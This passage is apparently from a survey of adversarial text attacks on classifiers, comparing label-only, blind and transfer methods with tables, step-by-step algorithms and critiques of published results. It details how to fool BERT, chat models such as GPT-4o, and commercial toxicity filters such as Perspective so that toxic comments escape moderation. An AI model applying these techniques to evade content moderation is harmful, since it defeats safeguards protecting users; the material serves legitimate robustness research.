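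Genetic search has returned too. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, which skips the ranking and picks words at random. It looks for substitutes whose embeddings suit up to four words on either side, then inserts the one that moves the prediction furthest towards an error. They compared it with BAE and with A2T, the fast attack that Yoo and Qi built for training. These are the results against BERT:

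| Attack | MR: accuracy | MR: words changed | MR: queries | AG News: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | – | – | 95.1% |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most, and against a convolutional network it reduced accuracy on MR from 76.8% to 5.8%. But it has no part-of-speech or similarity constraint, while BAE filters its candidates by both. GAversary also changed far more words, so the table doesn't show whether the genetic search caused the larger drop. The paper gives the population size as 60 in the text but 20 in a table.

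Compared with GAversary, TextFooler left its target, BERT, with lower accuracy on MR (11.5%) and changed fewer words (16.7%) despite its constraints, though it needed 166 queries. The classifiers and test samples differ, but GAversary's results don't suggest that seven years of further work on genetic search have made it better than a simple ranked attack.

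## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Ranking words by deletion doesn't work when the target model returns only a label, because deleting a single word seldom changes the label. An attacker learns more from texts near the decision boundary, where small edits can change the label. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed in *TextHacker* that replacing one word with a synonym rarely changes the label of the original text, but replacing a few words in a misclassified text often restores the correct label. Most label-only attacks therefore start with a heavily altered text that the model misclassifies, then undo as many changes as they can while keeping it misclassified.

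### From a wrong label back towards the original

Maheshwary and colleagues introduced this approach for synonym attacks. Most later papers call their attack HLBB. It works in four steps:

1. Choose 30% of the positions at random. Replace the words there one after another with random synonyms, querying each time, until the label changes. The synonyms come from the 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and must be the same part of speech.
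2. Put each original word back on its own and query again. If the wrong label survives, record how similar the text now is to the original.
3. Put these words back for good, starting with the one that gave the highest similarity, and stop just before the correct label returns.
4. Improve the remaining replacements with a genetic search.

The genetic search described earlier looks for texts that lower the correct label's score. HLBB doesn't have access to that score, so it searches for texts more similar to the original and uses the target model only to check that the label is still wrong. It keeps about 30 altered texts and mixes words from pairs of them. It then picks a changed position in each new text and tries the original word there. If that restores the correct label, it tries every synonym and, among those that keep the label wrong, chooses the one that makes the text most similar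 to the original.

Maheshwary and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Answers question, "Could i use both Avast and Avg to protect my computer?", followed by a reply recommending a free antivirus program for home users. The attack changed BERT's label from Technology to Music by replacing "computer" with "machinery". The start and end of the trace below are real, and the steps between are invented.

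| Stage | Change | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | protect → defend | Technology | continue |
| | recommend → propose | Technology | continue |
| | computer → apparatus | Technology | continue |
| | users → consumers | Music | wrong label found |
| Restore one word at a time | protect | Music | possible, similarity 0.82 |
| | recommend | Music | possible, similarity 0.80 |
| | users | Music | possible, similarity 0.78 |
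| | computer | Technology | not possible |
| Restore for good | protect | Music | restored |
| | recommend as well | Music | restored |
| | users as well | Technology | undone |
| Genetic search | apparatus → machinery | Music | more similar, kept |
| | users | Music | restored |

The attack could restore "users" while the other three words were still altered, but not after it had restored two of them. Restoring "users" became possible again once the attack replaced "apparatus" with "machinery". This is why the last stage keeps trying original words as well as new synonyms.

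Restoring words does most of the repair on long texts. These are Maheshwary and colleagues' averages against BERT:

| After this stage | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | SNLI: words changed | SNLI: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
| Restoring | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| Genetic search | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

The finished HLBB attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, while TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores, reduced it to 13.6% and changed twice as many words. HLBB did better despite having less information partly because TextFooler rejects every candidate below a similarity threshold, whereas HLBB only discards finished texts with more than 25% of their words changed. The comparison also leaves out the number of queries. Improving one position can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for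 the synonyms, and a single round of the genetic search can take about 1,500.

### Cheaper ways to repair the text

Later attacks keep the random start but replace the genetic search. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both by Ye and colleagues, use word embeddings to guide the repair. TextHoaxer stores the shift from each original word's embedding to its replacement's in a matrix, then estimates a gradient for that matrix. Its objective rewards similarity and penalises large shifts and many changed words. LeapAttack moves the text close to the boundary between labels, estimates the gradient there by random sampling, and looks for real words that lie in that direction. Both gradient estimates are noisy, and following a wrong one wastes queries.

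TextHacker learns from its own attempts. It keeps a table with a weight for every candidate word at every position, and all weights start at zero. After each swap it updates two of them:

| Label after the swap | New word | Old word | Position total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still wrong | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Correct again | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

A position with a low total seems to contribute little to the wrong label, so the attack picks it more often for the next swap. Half of these swaps restore the original word. The attack is about 4.5 times as likely to pick a position with a total of −1.5 as one with a total of +1.5. The signal is coarse because one step can change up to five words, which all receive the same reward or penalty.

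When Yu and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB with a limit of 2,000 queries per review, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of reviews and changed 3.4% of the words. Without its word weights, it succeeded almost as often (79.6%) but changed 6.2% of the words. Particle swarm search, which uses the classifier's scores but needs far more queries to work well, succeeded on only 60.3% with the same limit. On Amazon's sentiment service, TextHacker succeeded on 75% of reviews and the two older label-only attacks each succeeded on 65%, but the test used only 20 reviews, so the difference is two reviews.

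Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, noticed that an attacker needs no queries at all to measure similarity, and used this to save queries. Their attack also recalculates which word to restore after every restoration, where HLBB fixes the order in advance. It then improves each word that is still different:

1. Test five random synonyms of the original word on the target model. Among those that keep the wrong label, take the one that gives the most similar text. This is the transition word.
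2. Draw five synonyms of the transition word and measure how each would change the similarity, without querying.
3. Combine them into a direction u in embedding space that should raise the similarity.
4. From the original word's synonyms, choose the one that lies closest to this direction from the transition word and keeps the wrong label.

The direction is a weighted sum:

u = Σ α_j · (e_j − e_t), with α_j = (s_j − s_t) / Σ |s_l − s_t|

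e_t is the transition word's embedding and s_t is the similarity it gives, while e_j and s_j are the same quantities for the j-th synonym. Suppose the transition word lies at (1, 0) and gives a similarity of 0.80. One synonym at (1, 1) gives 0.84 and another at (0, 0) gives 0.78. Their weights are 0.67 and −0.33, so u = 0.67 · (0, 1) − 0.33 · (−1, 0) = (0.33, 0.67). The attack therefore moves towards the synonym that raises the similarity and away from the one that lowers it.

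Liu and colleagues compared the four repair methods that search for similarity, using 1,000 queries per text against BERT. Each table cell shows the similarity and the share of words changed.

| Attack | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 0.63 / 14.5% | 0.61 / 17.8% | 0.72 / 10.4% | 0.83 / 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 0.67 / 11.9% | 0.63 / 15.8% | 0.74 / 9.6% | 0.85 / 5.2% |
| LeapAttack | 0.62 / 14.6% | 0.63 / 16.1% | 0.73 / 9.9% | 0.84 / 5.0% |
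| HQA-Attack | 0.74 / 11.1% | 0.74 / 11.0% | 0.82 / 6.8% | 0.89 / 3.6% |

All four attacks left BERT with the same accuracy, at most 2.8%, because they share the random start, and only that step determines whether an attack finds a wrong label.

HQA-Attack has a clear lead, but most of the reduction in changed words again comes from restoring the original ones. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, the random start changed 31.0% of the words, restoring reduced this to 3.9%, and the direction estimates reduced it further to 3.3%. On 100 film reviews sent to Google's commercial service, with 350 queries per text, HQA-Attack reached a similarity of 0.82 and TextHoaxer reached 0.76, while both changed about 7% of the words.

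### LBA: counting which positions produce wrong labels

An attack that fixes one word before moving to the next can settle on a poor combination. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, keep every changed position open. After the usual random start and restoration, LBA repeatedly picks one of these positions at random and proposes a random synonym for it. Before spending a query on the new text, it computes an acceptance rate:

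α = min(1, π(new) · g(new → current) / (π(current) · g(current → new)))

The formula comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The term g adjusts for the similarity of the two texts. The term π estimates how promising a text is, and is the product of two parts. One is a quality score made up of similarity, the reduction in changed words, grammar and fluency. The other is the importance of the position that LBA has just changed:

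importance of position j = e^(f(j)) / Σ e^(f(t))

where f(j) counts how often position j has appeared in changes that produced a wrong label. LBA draws a random number and queries the target model only if α exceeds it, so it filters out weak proposals for free while still accepting an unlikely one now and then.

Because of the exponential, a position with five successes gets e³, or about 20, times the importance of a position with two, so a few lucky early results could steer the search for a long time. Even so, the counts help. Adding them to the quality score raised the share of LBA's accepted texts on MR that had the wrong label from 21.8% to 28.8%.

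Guo and colleagues set LBA's smallest budgets at about half what TextFooler needs. The table shows the share of words changed in BERT's inputs.

| Attack | MR, 50 queries | AG News, 100 | Yelp, 200 | IMDB, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 31.0% | 39.3% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 33.7% | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| LeapAttack | 23.6% | 31.8% | 23.0% | 19.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 25.4% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
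| LBA | 14.0% | 14.3% | 8.2% | 4.2% |

HQA-Attack no longer outperforms TextHoaxer when queries are this scarce, probably because its repeated restoration uses up much of the budget. LBA keeps a clear lead at larger budgets on long texts. With 1,000 queries on IMDB, it changed 3.7% of the words, compared with 8.8% for the next best attack.

### LimeAttack: estimating importance from labels

*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the original text instead. It ranks the words with LIME, which removes many words at once and fits a linear model to the results. The attack collects a label for as many masked versions of the text as the text has words, then uses each word's coefficient in the fitted model as its importance score. A 20-word review therefore takes 20 queries to rank. Yahoo questions average 151 words, so ranking the words in a question of that length would exceed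 a budget of 100 queries before the attack had replaced anything.

The published formula is meant to give more weight to masked texts that are closer to the original. However, it uses cosine similarity as the distance, which is largest for the closest texts, and divides its square by 25² = 625. As written, all the weights fall between 0.998 and 1, so the weighting has almost no effect.

LimeAttack goes through the ranked words with a beam of ten altered texts. Beam search normally keeps the texts with the lowest score for the correct label, but LimeAttack sees only the predicted label, which is the same for every unsuccessful text. It therefore fills a third of the beam with the texts most similar to the original, a third with the least similar, and a third with random ones. On MR, the attack succeeded against BERT on 39.3% of texts with this mixture, 35.8% when it kept only the most similar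 texts, and 31.5% when it kept only the least similar.

Although LimeAttack's ranking uses queries, replacing it with a random order slightly raised the average number of queries on MR, from 153 to 157, and lowered the success rate from 39.3% to 30.1%. LimeAttack's lead over other attacks is smaller than its gain over random order. With 100 queries and at most 10% of the words changed, it succeeded against BERT on 29.2% of MR texts and 14.6% of AG News items, compared with 27.0% and 13.7% for the best of the four older label-only attacks.

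### PivotAttack: finding the words that hold a label in place

LIME gives every word its own fixed amount, so it can miss words that matter only together. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, look for a set of words S that is enough to keep the label stable. They measure this with the retention precision, the probability that the label survives when S stays and random other words disappear:

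p_S = P(F(z) = F(X))

Here z is a randomly masked version of X that keeps every word in S. The pivot set is the smallest set for which p_S is probably at least 0.85. PivotAttack builds it one word at a time. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, but not often enough, so PivotAttack added "character", which brought the pair above the threshold.

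Estimating p_S accurately for every possible set would take too many queries, so PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines with few coins. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query is a coin, which pays out if the label survives. The algorithm, KL-LUCB, works as follows:

1. Query a few masked texts for each candidate set and record the share that keep the label.
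2. Compute a range of plausible values for each set's p_S. The range narrows as the number of queries N grows.
3. Compare the weakest of the leading sets with the strongest challenger, and spend the next queries on those two.
4. Stop when the leader's lower limit is no longer clearly below the challenger's upper limit.

A value q counts as plausible while N · d(p, q) < β, where p is the observed share and

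d(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q fits the observations. The parameter β sets how cautious the algorithm is and grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The published settings for this estimation are extremely loose, although Liang and colleagues call it rigorous. Before the search, PivotAttack tests five masked texts to see whether the input is worth attacking. If all five keep the label, the settings put the lower limit for p at 0.97, compared with 0.55 at the usual 5% error rate. The formal guarantee for the chosen set is only a probability of at least 15% that its retention precision is within 0.9 of the best, which rules out almost nothing.

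Pivot words can be enough to keep a label without being necessary for it, so replacing them may not change the label. In a review that calls a film "dull and boring", "dull" alone may keep the label negative and form the whole pivot set, but the label can stay negative after "dull" is replaced because "boring" remains. PivotAttack partly makes up for this by moving on to the words with the next highest estimates when it runs out of pivot words. But the search for pivot words can use up to 80% of the query budget, leaving as few as 20 of 100 queries for the replacements.

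With 100 queries against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of MR texts, compared with 41.3% for HyGloadAttack, which combines gradient estimates with word exchanges. Both succeeded on 9.7% of Yelp texts, but PivotAttack changed 1.0% of the words and HyGloadAttack changed 2.1%. On Amazon reviews, HyGloadAttack succeeded on 16.3% and PivotAttack on 15.5%.

Choosing the right words explains only part of these results. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with random words, success against an LSTM on Yelp fell from 16.8% to 13.7%, still above LimeAttack's 11.9%. Success fell almost as much, to 14.4%, when they instead kept the pivot set but fixed the limit on changed words at 10% rather than letting it vary with the remaining queries.

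### What a larger budget changes

On long texts, 100 queries are hardly enough for an attack that starts with random replacements. Changing 30% of a 133-word review can take 40 queries, and testing the effect of restoring each changed word takes another 40. That leaves 20 queries to bring the number of changed words below a limit of 13.

Results from two papers with overlapping authors show how much a larger query budget helps such attacks. Both tested a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model on Yelp. Liang and colleagues report results for 100 queries. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) reports results for 1,000 queries, with the added requirement of a similarity of at least 0.9.

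| Attack | Starting point | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | Original text | 3.7% | 16.2% |
| TextHacker | Random replacements | 3.7% | 32.0% |
| TextHoaxer | Random replacements | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| LeapAttack | Random replacements | 3.4% | 58.8% |

On long reviews, an attacker limited to a hundred queries has little reason to prefer one of these attacks over another, but with a thousand queries LeapAttack is far better than LimeAttack.

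Chen and colleagues' own method, OASIS, runs several attacks in a fixed order, because different attacks succeed on different texts. Each attack starts from the original text and can use whatever queries remain. To choose the order, Chen and colleagues tried chains of three attacks on their own BERT model with 100 MR texts, looking for a balance between a high success rate and few changed words. They chose HQA-Attack, followed by VIWHard, which uses a surrogate model to find important words, and then TextHacker. They used this same chain for every other model and dataset.

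They searched with an evolutionary algorithm because they considered testing every chain impractical. But seven attacks make only 7 · 6 · 5 = 210 ordered chains of three, which is fewer than the number of evaluations their settings allow (30 chains over ten generations).

OASIS succeeded on 64.2% of Yelp reviews against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, compared with 61.3% for HQA-Attack alone. The gap was wider on SST-2, where OASIS reached 42.0% and HQA-Attack 37.5%. A chain of the three attacks that had done best individually reached 40.1% on SST-2 and 49.5% on Yahoo, where OASIS reached 56.5%. The chain's Yahoo result is odd because the chain also begins with HQA-Attack, which reached 55.8% on its own. The chain should do at least as well as HQA-Attack unless HQA-Attack gets less than the full budget when it runs as part of the chain.

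### Language models as classifiers

Chat models can classify text when asked for a label, but these services often return no confidence scores. Zhu and colleagues tested LimeAttack on such models with 100 MR texts and 100 queries each. It succeeded on 61% of texts against GPT-3 and 25% against ChatGPT as of 2023. Before the attack, GPT-3 had an accuracy of 82% and ChatGPT 92%.

For LBA, Guo and colleagues attacked three chat models with 50 queries per MR text:

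| Target | Success | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the next best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96.6% | 11.4% | 14.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 89.6% | 14.9% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o was the hardest model to mislead and needed the most changes, though the paper's set-up lists it as the smaller GPT-4o mini. Replacing a fifth of the words means changing four in a 20-word sentence, which can alter its meaning, so some of the model's new labels may well be correct.

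PivotAttack's success rate depends heavily on whether the target model has been fine-tuned. On Yahoo questions with 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 93.5% of texts when Qwen2.5 worked from instructions alone and on 46.2% after fine-tuning. But without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 sorted only 23.7% of the questions into the right one of ten topics, so many of its correct answers were probably close to guesses that almost any change would overturn. Every attack in the comparison succeeded on at least 82% of texts in that setting, so PivotAttack's high success rate there is due more to the weak classifier than to the attack.

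Even that weakness is uncertain, because Liang and colleagues report 93.1% for TextHacker in this test, while Chen and colleagues report 14.2% for the same attack, model and dataset with ten times the budget. Their similarity threshold could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. On the fine-tuned model, whose labels are less of a guess, PivotAttack's 46.2% was barely ahead of HyGloadAttack's 45.8% and TextHacker's 45.5%.

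## Attacks that cannot query the target

Label-only attacks usually require submitting dozens of texts before one works, but someone trying to get a comment past a moderation filter may have only one attempt. That person can make a blind attack, which uses no model, or prepare a transfer attack on a surrogate model, hoping that the target relies on the same words.

### Random typos and missing spaces

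Random typos rarely work because most of them change words that hardly affect the prediction. When Li and colleagues modified a random 10% of the words in toxic comments, they changed the label of at most 1.4% of the comments. TextBugger changed about the same share of words in its white-box tests and succeeded on 82.5% to 94.8% of the comments.

Some blind attacks avoid this problem by damaging every word at once. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) describes earlier tests in which Gröndahl and colleagues put a space after every character, removed all the spaces, or added the word "love". Removing all the spaces and then adding "love" worked best. This makes sense for a word-level model, because the insult becomes one long unknown word and "love" is the only word it recognises.

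### VIPER's lookalike characters

VIPER decides separately for each character whether to replace it, with the same probability p every time. It then draws the replacement from up to 20 lookalikes. Eger and colleagues built three sources of lookalikes from the first 30,000 Unicode characters:

| Source | How it finds lookalikes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Draws each character on a 24 × 24 grid and compares the 576 brightness values | h → b |
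| Unicode names | Takes characters whose official names refer to the same letter in the same case | a → à |
| Accents | Uses one hand-picked accented form for each of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters | c → ĉ |

Matching characters by name sometimes produces poor lookalikes. The Cyrillic "и" counts as a match for "i", although it looks more like a reversed "n". The paper also states that the chance of picking a lookalike is proportional to its distance from the original. This would favour the least similar ones, so the authors probably meant the opposite.

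Human readers had almost no trouble with the accents. They restored 75% of the accented sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones, where they made copying mistakes such as using the wrong quotation marks. The image-based lookalikes were the hardest to read because they can turn one letter into another and alter digits. The models did about equally badly with accents and name-based lookalikes, so an attacker has little reason to use anything harder to read than accents.

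The damage varied by task. With 40% of the characters replaced, three programs that label parts of speech fell below 60% of their normal score. Toxic comment classification lost 30% of its score only when 90% of the characters had changed. The 30% figure understates the damage, because the measure for this task gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, so a good classifier can't lose much more than half its score.

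VIPER's main weakness is that it chooses positions at random. If each character changes with probability p = 0.1, a six-letter word has a 1 − 0.9^6 = 47% chance of at least one change. With p = 0.4 the chance is 95%, but nearly all other six-letter words change too. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* used both settings, 0.1 for readability and 0.4 for success.

At p = 0.1, Eger and colleagues lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments. In 55% of these cases, VIPER had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive words. The score is the sum of the probabilities of six kinds of toxicity. Altering a slur could reduce a comment's score from 3.29 to 0.11, while altering "he" had little effect. An attacker could change only the insults, and would not need a model to do so.

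### Do other models fall for the same text?

The TextFooler paper tested transfer by taking altered texts that had fooled one model and giving them to two others. The models tested included InferSent and ESIM, two older entailment models.

| Dataset | Model the texts had fooled | Accuracy of the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | LSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | CNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
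| IMDB | BERT | CNN 84.1%, LSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

On IMDB, the reviews that fooled BERT lowered the other models' accuracy by only about five points. Reviews that fooled the CNN barely affected BERT, which had an accuracy of 90.9% before any attack. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so its texts may lie just across the surrogate's decision boundary, and a model with a slightly different boundary can still classify them correctly.

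Transfer looks much stronger on SNLI, where the texts that fooled BERT lowered the other two models' accuracy by 26 and 32 points. TextFooler changed a larger share of the words there. Some of its replacements also change the correct answer, as replacing "kid" with "girl" can, and a competent model should then change its answer.

The paper's table doesn't support its conclusion that texts made with the more accurate model, BERT, transfer better. The CNN, the LSTM, InferSent and ESIM were each tested on texts made with BERT and texts made with one other model, and only ESIM was less accurate on the BERT texts.

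### What the two models need to share

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested transfer between 63 models trained on the same data. For each surrogate, they took 500 texts that had fooled it and counted how many fooled another model. These are their averages for PWWS on AG News:

| Surrogate | LSTM as target | CNN as target | BERT family as target |
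|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Even between models of the same type, more than half the texts failed to transfer. Transfer from the older networks to BERT was the least successful. Yuan and colleagues observed that BERT and its relatives spread their attention over more words, so changing a few keywords has less effect.

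Researchers measured how differences between the surrogate and target models affect transfer by varying one property at a time. The baseline was transfer between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. With PWWS, a different way of splitting the text (into words, pieces of words or characters) reduced transfer by about 29 percentage points on both AG News and MR. A different architecture reduced it by 20 points on AG News and 15 on MR, different word embeddings by 9 and 11, and a different number of layers by 7 and 5. With a genetic search, no difference reduced transfer by more than five points, so the choice of surrogate matters much more for PWWS than for the genetic search.

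Training data matters as well, since GBDA's transfer attack on Yelp was much weaker when its surrogate had learned from film reviews.

### TextBugger's texts on commercial services

Li and colleagues used three models of their own (logistic regression, a CNN and an LSTM) to alter texts, then sent the texts to online services they knew nothing about. On IMDB, 14.5% to 31.4% of the altered texts fooled another model or service, and on MR, 16.5% to 39.5% did. These rates are far below those of a direct attack but far above those of random changes, so the three models did help to find which words to change.

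The highest transfer rates came from toxic comments. Comments altered to fool a logistic regression model also fooled ParallelDots 54.3% of the time and Aylien 49.7%, but Google's Perspective only 38.1%. ParallelDots and Aylien were also the least accurate services on unaltered comments, at 72.4% and 74.5%, while Perspective reached 98.7%. Li and colleagues do not say whether they excluded comments that a service had already misclassified before they were altered. If those comments were included, much of the apparent transfer to ParallelDots and Aylien could be errors the services would have made anyway.

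### Swaps learned from the training data

Models trained on the same texts pick up the same accidental links between words and labels. Yuan and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs no model at all, only labelled texts. They measured how strongly a word w goes with a label z by its pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. With two labels, the value of replacing w with v in a text labelled z is

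h = [PMI(w, z) − PMI(v, z)] + [PMI(v, other label) − PMI(w, other label)]

In the MR training data, "excruciating" has a PMI of 6.478 with negative reviews and 0 with positive ones. "Harrowing" has a PMI of 3.671 with negative reviews and 6.256 with positive ones, perhaps because critics use it to praise serious films. Replacing "excruciating" with "harrowing" in a negative review therefore scores 9.063, the sum of the 2.807 fall in negative PMI and the 6.256 rise in positive PMI. The attack applies the highest-scoring swaps until it has changed 30% of the words.

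A stronger version, HAWR (highly-transferable adversarial word replacement), replaces the PMI values with measurements from six surrogates. It tries every permitted swap in every training text and averages the effect on the surrogates' raw scores. The success rates below are for BERT:

| Attack | Queries per text | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI swaps | 0 | 19.7% | 45.1% |
| HAWR | 0 | 33.0% | 58.3% |
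| PWWS | 178 (AG News), 98 (MR) | 33.2% | 78.5% |

Word counts alone are enough to fool BERT on nearly half the MR sentences, but only if the attack is allowed to make many changes. HAWR matches PWWS on AG News but not on MR. On SNLI, HAWR does about as well as TextFooler against three models that were not used to build the rules (68.4% to 73.8% for HAWR, 67.7% to 75.8% for TextFooler).

### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

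HotFlip learns nothing from one text that helps with the next. Gil and colleagues trained a network, DistFlip, to predict its choices:

1. Train a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments, to serve as the surrogate.
2. Run HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the surrogate's toxicity score falls below 0.15.
3. Save every flip as a training example, consisting of the text before the flip, the position and the new character.
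4. Train an LSTM that reads the text in both directions to predict the position and the new character.

DistFlip needs no gradient to attack a new comment. It runs once per flip, and each run takes 12 milliseconds. The best version learned from HotFlip+, the slower variant that checks its shortlisted flips, and needed an average of 5.05 flips to fool the surrogate. HotFlip needed 4.5 flips with a beam of ten, but took 39 times as long per comment. With a beam of five, it needed 4.6 flips and took 19 times as long. On the 85% of comments that don't mostly repeat profanities, DistFlip needed 1.88 flips, fewer than HotFlip with either beam.

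Gil and colleagues then attacked 136 toxic comments until the surrogate's score was below 0.5, and submitted the results to Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, after five flips per comment. In one case, changing "die" to "dke" in "to be driven away and die" lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.32. They report that 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic", but this includes comments that became "uncertain" (scores from 0.3 to 0.7). They showed that imitating HotFlip is faster than running it, but they give no result for HotFlip's own texts on Perspective, so the test doesn't show whether imitation helps or harms transfer.

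### SEP-Attack: several surrogates and ten texts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, combine four surrogates. To attack BERT, they use ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN. A text's score is the weighted sum of the surrogates' margins:

δ(X) = Σ w_n · [score of the correct label − highest score of any other label]

The lower δ is, the more strongly the surrogates' outputs favour a wrong label. Nobody knows which surrogate most resembles the target, so the attack uses four different sets of weights. To choose them, it draws a random pool of weight sets and selects a varied group with a determinantal point process, which favours groups whose matrix of dot products has a large determinant. For two surrogates, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while the similar pair (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.01.

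For each set of weights, the attack repeats these steps ten times:

1. Delete each word in turn and record δ. Words whose deletion lowers δ most are the most likely to come early in the replacement order, which is partly random.
2. Replace words in that order with the synonym that lowers δ most, until the changes exceed a limit of 20%.
3. Restore original words, always choosing the one that leaves δ lowest, until the changes are down to 15%.

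In a 100-word review, if the limits refer to the share of words, this means changing about 20 words and then restoring five. Changing extra words first lets the attack restore those that the deletion ranking had overrated. The attack also keeps lowering δ after the surrogates' labels have changed, whereas TextFooler would stop.

This produces 40 altered texts, from which the attack picks ten. To choose them, it swaps some of the replacements in each text for close synonyms and favours texts whose average δ stays low, on the theory that a text that still works after small changes will also work on a different model. This selection makes little difference, since without it success against BERT on AG News fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%, or about two texts in 500. Using random weights instead of varied ones gave 57.3%.

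The full attack did far better than older transfer attacks against BERT. The query-based attacks in the last column could use 100 queries per text.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack | HAWR | TextFooler on several surrogates | Best query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 38.0% | 19.1% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 12.7% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 25.9% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

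The last column makes query-based attacks look weak on long texts. A limit of 100 queries stops TextFooler before it finishes ranking the words of an average IMDB review. SEP-Attack is also allowed to change up to 15% of a review, which is about 32 words on IMDB, while TextFooler needed to change only 13.

On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack fooled Google's commercial service 75.3% of the time and Alibaba's 64.1%. Against Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% of news items. None of the four surrogates was a large language model, so an attack can transfer to a different kind of model from its surrogates.

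### When several tries become a label-only attack

Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of the ten texts fools the target. The attacker has to see the target's labels to know which one worked. Extra tries can raise the success rate a great deal: if each text had an independent 10% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% of the time. The real gain is smaller because ten versions of the same review tend to fail together, but the success rate for ten tries is still a poor estimate of the rate for one. GBDA's transfer attack allowed up to 1,000 tries. Even VIPER, a blind attack by design, averaged three queries per sentence in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues.

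SEP-Attack and GBDA prepare their texts beforehand and use each label the target returns only to decide whether to stop, while a label-only search uses each label to choose the next change.

An attacker can also collect the labels in advance. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) query the target for labels on 50 texts, group the texts and their labels into clusters, and train a surrogate to predict the cluster. Clustering lets the method handle chat models that answer "happy" when the permitted label is "joy". With one query per attacked text, the attack succeeded on up to 50.8% of texts. The surrogate cannot be trained without the 50 labelling queries, which add 0.05 to the average number of queries per text when spread over 1,000 attacked texts.

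Li and colleagues and Gil and colleagues submitted a single altered version of each text, so their tests are a better guide than SEP-Attack's results to what an attacker can achieve with one attempt and no earlier answers from the target.

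## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

A success rate counts every changed prediction, but a changed prediction is an error only if the correct label stayed the same. TextFooler once turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative. Most readers would probably do so too. The figure that matters is therefore

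real error rate = success rate × share of successful texts that keep their correct label

An attack that succeeds on 90% of texts, but keeps the correct label in only two thirds of those, has found errors on 60%.

### The developers' own tests

Jin and colleagues tested two sets of 100 texts altered by TextFooler, MR sentences that had misled an LSTM and SNLI pairs that had misled BERT. Two native English speakers judged each set. They rated the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered texts from 1 to 5. The altered MR sentences scored 4.01 and the originals 4.22, while the altered SNLI pairs scored 4.27 and the originals 4.50. The labels the judges gave the altered texts matched those of the originals 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI.

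TextFooler's success rate against BERT on SNLI was about 96%, so the formula gives a real error rate of about 81%. This estimate is probably a little low, because people sometimes disagree about unaltered pairs too.

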